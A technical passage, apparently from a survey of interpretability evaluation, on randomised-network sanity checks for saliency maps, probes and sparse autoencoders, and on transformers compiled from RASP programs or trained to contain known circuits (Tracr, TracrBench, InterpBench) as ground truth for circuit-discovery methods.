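Before training, a network's weights are random and it has no learned mechanism for any task, so if a method reports one, the result is a false positive. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to align an algorithm perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. Readers can tell that something is wrong with this result without knowing how a trained Pythia works.

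Researchers can get this correct answer for any architecture by drawing new random weights, without relying on an interpretability method. But it only establishes that something is absent. If the hospital scrambles the weights of its X-ray classifier and the attribution map still highlights the corner with the metal letter, the original map was right by luck, because the method would have produced it whatever the classifier had learned.

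### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this check on saliency maps, a common name for attribution maps for images, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took Inception v3, a trained image classifier, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

Randomizing the network substantially changed maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Guided Backpropagation computes a similar gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

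In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

An edge detector, which involves no network at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained why with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $l$ at a pixel is

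$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat region, all the neighbouring values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge they differ, and the edge shows up in the map even if $w$ is random.

Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on how its maps were compared. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, the bird in one image remained visible after they had randomised several blocks. But the correlation with the original map, with signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the image stays visible in the map even if the gradient is noise, and a person looking at the map could easily miss that the explanation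 had changed.

### Random labels for probes

Probes need a different control because a probe also learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and invented a task that the network could not have learned. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they assigned each vocabulary word one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

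They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds information a linear probe misses.

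Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the model processes their context. A linear probe for parts of speech labelled 96.3% of words correctly on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied heavily on recognising the word, which is a good clue to its part of speech. The word is harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe there had to use something the model had computed.

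*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its method, which extracts labels from a language model by prompting, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it appear to be the least selective method, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The objection is a good one because each random label depends on the word, so a network that preserves the word's identity makes the control task easier. Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a network together. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this, but it also means that we can't use selectivity to rank probes independently of the network.

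### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They redrew the weights at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In one version they also randomised the token embeddings, and in another they kept the trained ones. They also tested the models with their weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

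They then scored 100 learned directions from each autoencoder by *auto-interpretability*. A language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a description of what the direction responds to. The language model is then given other passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the direction is active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise in place of embeddings scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models.

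Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the input. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of properties that are mostly zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same few properties remain active, but along different directions, so an autoencoder may be able to find them. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to increase this sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

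A description such as "active on the word *serendipitous*" can be correct for a random transformer, so its high score does not show that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues found a difference when they also measured the range of tokens each direction responded to. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised models most of them still responded to only one or a few. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

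*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, followed this up on one layer of Pythia-1B. Auto-interpretability was again only slightly higher for the trained model than for the random one. Tests that used labelled concepts, such as the topic of a text or the profession in a biography, mostly separated the two models clearly. However, the random model scored higher on a test of whether removing the directions for one concept leaves others intact. *SAEBench* cautions against giving this result much weight, because the score depends on probes that start from a lower accuracy on the random model. Even so, probes on the random model's residual stream reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% on the trained model's.

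Some methods do much better on this check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a transformer's raw dimensions without training an autoencoder. It searched for 175 features. None met its threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random initialisation, so it is hard to tell how much these counts would vary between initialisations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related control that randomises the autoencoder instead of the transformer.

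### A significance test

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the dead salmon in its title seemed to respond during a brain scan because the analysis did not correct for the number of locations tested. As a counterpart, the researchers used BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. They ran it on 300 IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each review. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on reviews it had not been trained on.

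The correlations are weak evidence, since one in twenty unrelated components will pass a test at the 5% level. The probe probably succeeded because a random BERT still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different vectors, and the average over a review keeps some trace of its words. The information was present in the vectors, but the network had not learned to extract it.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

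$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applied this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the effects shrank substantially. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. The last layers of the trained model beat randomised layers by about 25 standard deviations,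 so this effect survived the comparison.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a test with more sentences might have detected it. The paper also slightly overstates its case when it claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if all the weights are random. The test only limits how often they occur, and at the 5% level up to one in twenty random networks would still pass. Someone who tests every layer also has to correct for multiple comparisons, as the salmon researchers urged their colleagues to do.

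### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which control they used, because each removes something different.

| Control | What it preserves | What a difference from the trained network can show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training made a difference somewhere |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | Also what the embeddings learned | The trained layers matter, not just the embeddings |
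| Activations rotated at random | All the information in the layer | The original neurons are special |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early on | The finding depends on later training |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, images and memorisation | The finding depends on the real link between images and labels |

The geography experiment used the second control. Its embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%. The paper concludes that the trained model learned something about space beyond its embeddings. But a layer that passed the embeddings through unchanged would also score above 38%, so testing this conclusion requires comparing the trained layers with the embeddings as well as with random layers.

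Rotation is a useful control for claims about single neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated one layer of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy barely changed (51.7%, compared with 51.9% without rotation), but the individual units became less interpretable. The match between neurons and human concepts therefore depended on the original axes and was not required by the task. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found no such drop in interpretability in two image classifiers that lack a non-linear function after each block's final addition, so the effect depends on the architecture. Rotation cannot test a linear probe or distributed alignment search, because both learn their own axes and would find the same information again.

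Researchers can use partly trained networks to check whether a finding appears when the network gains the related ability. The score of Sutter and colleagues' linear map roughly followed this pattern. The way the random weights are drawn also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matched to the trained ones resembled the trained model more than networks at their original initialization did.

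A control network with random weights may still contain something to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a linear probe can read many functions of the input from a random network. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, therefore calls its random models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". They show how well the architecture, tokenization and a fitted readout predict brain responses before the language model is trained.

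### Misleading passes and failures

A saliency method can fail the randomisation check and still identify image regions that affect the classifier's confidence. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the regions that each method marked as important and measured how that confidence changed. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation check, clearly outperformed several gradient methods on this blurring test, even though they had done better on the randomisation check.

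Their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a randomised layer. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the logits after randomisation still correlated with the original ones. The network had stayed similar, so a similar map would be correct.

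This is a strong objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change under partial randomisation. It is less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation, since Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in its maps even when every layer was random. Its good results in the blurring test may not be a convincing defence either, because blurring destroys edges, and an edge detector might do well on that test without describing what the network had learned.

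Passing is even easier to misread. Binder and colleagues showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. One common measure of similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two independent noise maps have an expected covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

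A map that isn't noisy can also pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on the metal letter, but a method's map outlines the cloudy patch in the lung. When the weights are random, the same method produces a scatter of dots. The map passes because it depends on what the classifier learned, even though it highlights the wrong part of the image.

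## Transformers compiled from known programs

Random networks can't show whether a method finds the right mechanism in a network that has one. To test that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can make one by writing a short program and using a compiler to calculate weights that make a transformer carry it out. The resulting compiled transformer gets its weights from the program alone, without training.

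### A programming language for transformers

These programs are usually written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced. RASP allows only operations that a transformer can perform. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each token position, and two variables, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

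An *elementwise* operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A program moves information between positions, as an attention head does, by using `select` and `aggregate` together. `select` compares two sequences and marks which positions each position should attend to. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Suppose the values are 10, 20 and 30. If the first position attends only to itself, the second to nothing and the third to the first two, the result is 10, 0, 15.

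These operations correspond to types of layer, so a program also predicts how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. *Thinking Like Transformers* compared such predictions with trained transformers and found them helpful. This is some evidence that RASP captures the limits on what trained transformers can do, although two networks can need the same number of heads and still run different algorithms.

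### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented the compiler that most later work uses. Their main example is a program that returns, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
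2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. For inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Build a component for each operation. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a look-up table if its inputs are categories. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head.
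4. Assign the components to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable ever uses. A number takes one dimension. A category takes one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest.
6. Merge the components within each layer and write out the weight matrices.

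In RASP, a position either attends to another or doesn't, whereas a real attention head gives each position a weight between 0 and 1. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to make the pattern almost all-or-nothing. A real head's weights must also add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every input, and a head attends to the marker when the program selects no other position.

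### The program step by step

The compiled network for this program has 14 dimensions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the program needs only one of each. The first MLP computes `is_x`, and the head in the second attention layer averages it over all positions so far. The first attention layer does nothing, because a head can't average `is_x` before it has been computed. The second MLP also does nothing, and the network reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

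For the input x a c x, the computation is as follows:

| Position | Token | `is_x`, from the first MLP | Values the head averages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

A correct circuit would have four connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the head, from the position embeddings to the head, and from the head to the output. It would leave out the first attention layer and the last MLP. Miller and colleagues showed with this same program that the connection from the position embeddings belongs in the circuit under some types of ablation but not others.

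Researchers can also use the answer key to check more detailed claims. After the first MLP, the residual stream records whether the token is "x" in both `is_x` and one of the token dimensions. A probe would find the information in either place, but the head reads only `is_x`. Changing `is_x` from 1 to 0 at the first position changes the outputs to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Making the same change to the token dimension at that stage has no effect. In a trained language model, researchers wouldn't know in advance which copy mattered. Here they do, so they can test whether a method distinguishes the copy the network uses from the one it doesn't.

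### Recovering the compiled circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on this network and on a compiled network that reverses a list. The other methods were Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by gradients. The answer keys had 10 and 15 connections and describe the networks in finer detail than the four connections above. Conmy and colleagues varied how many connections each method kept and plotted the share of correct connections it found against the share of wrong ones it included. The area under this curve is 1 if the method recovers the circuit perfectly.

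| Method | Fraction of x, other inputs | Fraction of x, zeros | Reversal, other inputs | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

"Other inputs" and "zeros" refer to the activations that replaced the original ones. A score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than guessing here, because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between the circuits they found with pessimistic estimates. ACDC also scored perfectly with zeros when they divided the networks into single neurons and residual-stream dimensions.

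The low scores reflect a problem with the answer key more than with ACDC. The key was based on zero ablation, and Miller and colleagues got perfect recovery from all three methods once the key, the search and the units of ablation matched. They could find the mismatch by reading the program, which specifies exactly what each connection carries. If ACDC's result had differed from a human-found circuit in GPT-2, it would have been much harder to tell which was wrong.

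These are very easy cases, however. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, has 1,041 connections.

### Compressing a compiled network

Trained networks often seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. Tracr networks have no superposition because every variable gets its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to introduce it by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions.

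They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix $W$ that translates between the original $D$ dimensions and a smaller number $d$. Each layer reads from the small stream through $W$, does its usual computation and writes the result back through $W$. If $f$ is the original network's output and $h_i$ the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the compressed network, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\right].$$

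The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards getting there by the same intermediate steps.

Lindner and colleagues could reduce the transformer compiled from the program that counts x's from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. In an 8-dimensional version that they examined more closely, the variables that matter, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the irrelevant tokens a, b and c disappeared, and the position dimensions overlapped, as one would expect from superposition. `is_x` also shared some of its space with the token dimension for "x", presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis didn't separate the useful variables from the useless ones. Lindner and colleagues could make these observations only because they knew what every original dimension meant.

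A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one and using that count as the number's new position. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original stores the new position as a category, with one dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number.

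Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels no longer give the exact ground truth for this network. This is true for claims about how the network encodes the position. But a description of the algorithm, such as "it works out where each number belongs and moves it there", may still be correct. The similarity score can't show whether it is, because the score falls whenever the encoding changes, even if the algorithm stays the same. Either way, a little training made the labels uncertain as ground truth, although half of the training objective was meant to prevent this.

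### Producing more test programs

Two programs are too few to compare methods, and RASP is awkward to write because familiar algorithms need a different form in it. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, therefore asked language models to write the programs. Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 test inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator.
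4. Tracr can turn it into weights.
5. The finished transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer chose 121 algorithms. A version of GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of them, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. They set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and compared several models on the remaining 101. GPT-4 Turbo did best, solving 57 with five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty came from RASP rather than the algorithms. In RASP it mostly solved the easy tasks, and it scored only 0.29 out of 1 when programs were weighted by their number of RASP operations.

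The programs and transformers in the finished collection are still fairly small. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP operations, although one uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them.

Compiled programs can also provide several known algorithms for one task. Sun and Toneva used RASP to build the six solutions to their permutation task. Researchers can use such a set to test claims about algorithms directly, since a network's answers alone don't reveal which of the six it uses.

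### Newer compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) removes two of Tracr's restrictions. Its compiler supports loops by reusing the same layer weights. One of its programs determines whether a list contains an odd number of 1s by moving a running result one position to the right on each pass through the layer. For the input 1, 0, 1, it returns 1, 1, 0 after two passes. The final 0 means that the whole list contains an even number of 1s.

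ALTA's other change is to store a list of rules instead of look-up tables, which makes larger programs practical. Tracr's tables need an entry for every combination of values, so a table that checks whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 words would need $26^5$ entries, or about 11.9 million. ALTA would need about one rule for each word. But it still has no probabilistic outputs and only limited arithmetic, and like Tracr it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers include.

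Several projects put compiled circuits inside ordinary language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils RASP algorithms into pretrained models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) calculates the added weights directly, without training. According to the paper, Tracr assumes several features that modern transformers no longer have, such as an unnormalised residual stream and a separate embedding for each absolute position. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained network into a larger model. Researchers could use models like these to test whether a method finds the inserted circuit among thousands of ordinary components. The inserted part would still look artificial, though. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, less than 0.06% of the compiled weights are non-zero.

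Other recent work does not use a special language. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model reads a specification in plain English and writes Python code that builds the weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also turns explanations into weights without a compiler.

Language models can now write the weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to write a small network that plays the computer game Breakout, giving all 20,486 weights in one reply without running any code. The networks from three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307 points. Other researchers had reported a score of 517 for a network Astra wrote earlier.

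Only 815 of that earlier network's weights are non-zero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate them into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models described the same plan, which matched Astra's description of the network's design. In this plan, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

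Having a language model write the weights could make test networks more varied, but the answer key would be less reliable than a compiler's. Tracr derives the weights from the program by fixed rules, whereas a language model's description of the design could be wrong. Translating the weights back into code is a good check, but it also requires interpretation, so a researcher who used the translation as an answer key would be scoring one interpretability method against another.

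### Unnatural weights and unnatural tasks

The main objection to compiled networks is that they differ too much from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, list the differences: in compiled networks, most weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. They compared a compiled and an ordinarily trained transformer on the fraction-of-x task and found very different distributions of weights. They add that Lindner and colleagues' compression doesn't solve this, because components that were entirely zero stay in the network. They therefore trained networks with more natural weights to follow the same programs.

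In Astra's network for Breakout, 4% of the weights are nonzero, and their median size is 10. In a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08.

Having many zero weights doesn't by itself make a network unnatural. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) discusses transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, whose remaining weights form small, readable circuits. But those transformers learned their circuits, whereas the circuits in Tracr's networks are readable because the compiler built them that way.

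The limited range of tasks is a more lasting problem, because a compiler needs a program and many things networks do well have no short one. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits, its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same design reached 97%. RASP also can't express components that make one word somewhat more likely than another, though these are common in language models. Tracr builds one component for each operation, so its networks have no spare heads like those in the indirect-object circuit unless the programmer writes them in.

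A transformer may not learn an algorithm through training, even when a suitable program exists. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to follow the intermediate steps of their programs, but in some cases the transformers still didn't learn the algorithm.

### Failing and passing on compiled networks

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which are simpler. If so, researchers should be reluctant to use a method on trained transformers when it has failed on compiled ones.

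The argument is reasonable but has exceptions. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on properties that only trained networks have. Tracr's sharp attention could make such a method fail. When a head attends to exactly one position, a small change to its attention scores has almost no effect, so a method that estimates importance from small changes could miss a connection the head completely depends on. Matuszek and colleagues saw a similar effect with Integrated Gradients in their handwritten graph networks. The ACDC results were also a false alarm, but the answer key caused it. So a failure is a reason to reject a method only after researchers have found its cause. They can usually find it in a compiled model, because they can look up what each weight is for.

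Passing a test on a compiled network is weaker evidence than failing one. A method that lists every component with a non-zero weight would succeed on the fraction-of-x network, leaving out the two idle layers and finding every component that matters. On GPT-2, it would list the entire network. Lindner and colleagues worry about this kind of exploitation and call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. This would make the networks harder to read, but the idle layers would still have zero weights, so the same method would still leave them out.

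Goworek and colleagues' results show how much success on a written network can overstate a method's ability on trained ones. Astra and Opus 5.5 could translate the written Breakout network into exact code, even without being told that it played a game. But when Astra read the weights of networks trained on three new games, it mostly recovered only where objects were on the board, which a simple heat map of the input weights also shows. It missed most of the rules, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game that didn't fit. The tests aren't a controlled comparison, because the first was to recover the network's strategy and the second was to recover the game it had learned.

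### More than one correct program

The source program is not the only right answer for a compiled network, because different programs can produce the same weights. Tracr, for instance, merges consecutive elementwise operations into one. Suppose one programmer writes `y = 3*indices` and then `z = y + 1`, while another writes `z = 3*indices + 1`. If nothing else uses `y`, both programs should compile to the same network, which doesn't store `y` anywhere. A method that reported `y` would be wrong about the weights even though it matched the first program.

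The program can also be less detailed than the network. It doesn't mention the marker at the start of the input or the idle layers, and it doesn't say how Tracr counts. To find how many positions a `select` has marked, the compiled head attends equally to those $w$ positions and the marker, and reads a 1 only from the marker. Its output is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+w},$$

and the next MLP converts this into $w$. "It counts the marked positions" and "it computes a reciprocal and then inverts it" are both true of these layers, at different levels of description.

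This problem is milder than the one Méloux and colleagues found in trained networks, because the compiler records how it translated each operation. A researcher can use that record to work out which alternative descriptions fit the weights and credit a method that finds any of them.

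## Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues objected that transformers compiled from programs have unnatural weights, but they still wanted to know the correct circuit in advance. So they chose which parts of a transformer should carry out each step of the program, then trained it by gradient descent until those parts did.

### Training with interchange interventions

The method they built on is *interchange intervention training* (IIT), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It uses the same comparison as distributed alignment search (DAS). But the designers decide where the network should hold a variable instead of searching for it, and training changes the weights until swapping activations there has the effect the algorithm predicts. If $A$ is the algorithm, $V$ one of its variables and $\Pi$ the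 components of the network $N$ that should hold $V$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,c} \ell\big(A_{V \leftarrow V(c)}(b),\; N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big),$$

where $b$ is the base input, $c$ the counterfactual input and $\ell$ a measure of how far apart the two outputs are. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

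Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs are 0 or 1, its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is positive. It is right on all four possible inputs. Now suppose the designers want $h_1$ to hold the first input and $h_2$ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base input and copy $h_1$ from a run on (1, 0). The algorithm now has a 1 in both places, so it outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". It makes six errors of this kind in 32 possible swaps, so its IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on this one pair raises the result to about 0.13 and the IIA to 100%. The answers to ordinary inputs stay the same throughout, so ordinary training would have had nothing to correct.

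Geiger and colleagues used IIT to give networks a sensible internal structure so that they would generalise better. On three tasks, it did better than training on extra data or extra objectives derived from the same algorithm. Although they weren't trying to build test cases, IIT is suited to that purpose because it puts a chosen algorithm in a chosen place in the network, so the correct explanation is known in advance.

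### Components outside the circuit

For that purpose IIT has a gap. Gupta and colleagues explain it with a network that has to compute $3x + 2$ and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose training produces

$$h_1 = 3x + 2, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = -x,$$

and the network outputs the sum. The answer is always right. Swapping $h_1$, the component in the circuit, also works: with a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the output goes from 5 to 17, as it should, because $h_2$ and $h_3$ still cancel. But copying $h_2$ alone from the counterfactual run changes the output from 5 to 9, although the answer key treats $h_2$ as irrelevant. IIT never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so nothing in the training keeps them out of the computation.

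Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second loss and called the result *strict interchange intervention training*. At each step, training also picks a component $U$ outside the circuit, replaces its activation with the one from another input, and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$ to the base input:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,c} \ell\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow U(c)}(b)\big).$$

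In the example, training would penalise an output of 9 where the answer is 5 until $h_2$ and $h_3$ stopped affecting the result. *Strict IIA* is the share of these additional swaps that leave the output unchanged. A third loss keeps the network accurate without interventions.

When Gupta and colleagues trained networks with IIT alone, components outside the circuit often had strong effects on the output. In the 16 main networks trained with the strict version, which adds the extra loss, no outside component changed more than 9% of outputs in their tests, and in 12 of those networks the highest percentage rounds to zero.

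Swapping one outside component at a time can still miss two that compensate for each other, like the two sufficient pathways discussed earlier, because swapping either one alone would have no effect. Gupta and colleagues call this backup behaviour. To discourage it in the networks they trained later, they gave every outside component a 50% chance of being swapped and made all the swaps at once.

### InterpBench

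The resulting collection, InterpBench, contains 86 networks. Eighty-five follow programs that Tracr can compile, including 59 from TracrBench, and their tasks range from removing repeated tokens to flagging spam by its keywords. The designers gave these networks up to four attention heads per layer, more than the programs need, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They trained the 16 main networks until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on validation data, and the later networks come very close.

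The last network performs the indirect-object task with a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It has six layers with four heads each. One step of the circuit finds the position of the repeated name, another passes this information on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to an entire layer.

As evidence that planted networks are realistic, they compared them with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, the KL divergence of the weight distribution from the ordinary network's was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the planted one. They also ran ACDC at a range of settings, replaced the components it rejected with average activations, and measured how accurate each network remained. Averaged over five tasks, these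 accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 between planted and ordinary networks, and 0.57 between compiled and ordinary ones.

These results show that planted networks look more like small trained networks than compiled ones do. But Gupta and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 small suggest that they don't closely resemble language models. Swapping a component of GPT-2 small's published indirect-object circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. These figures exclude the first MLP, which affects nearly every answer but whose place in the circuit is unclear. In the planted version, swapping the median component of the circuit changed 99% of answers, and no outside component changed more than 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may spread the task over more components or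 have more redundancy. If so, a planted circuit is much more clearly separated from the rest of its network than the circuits people look for in language models, and should be easier to find.

### Ranking the discovery methods

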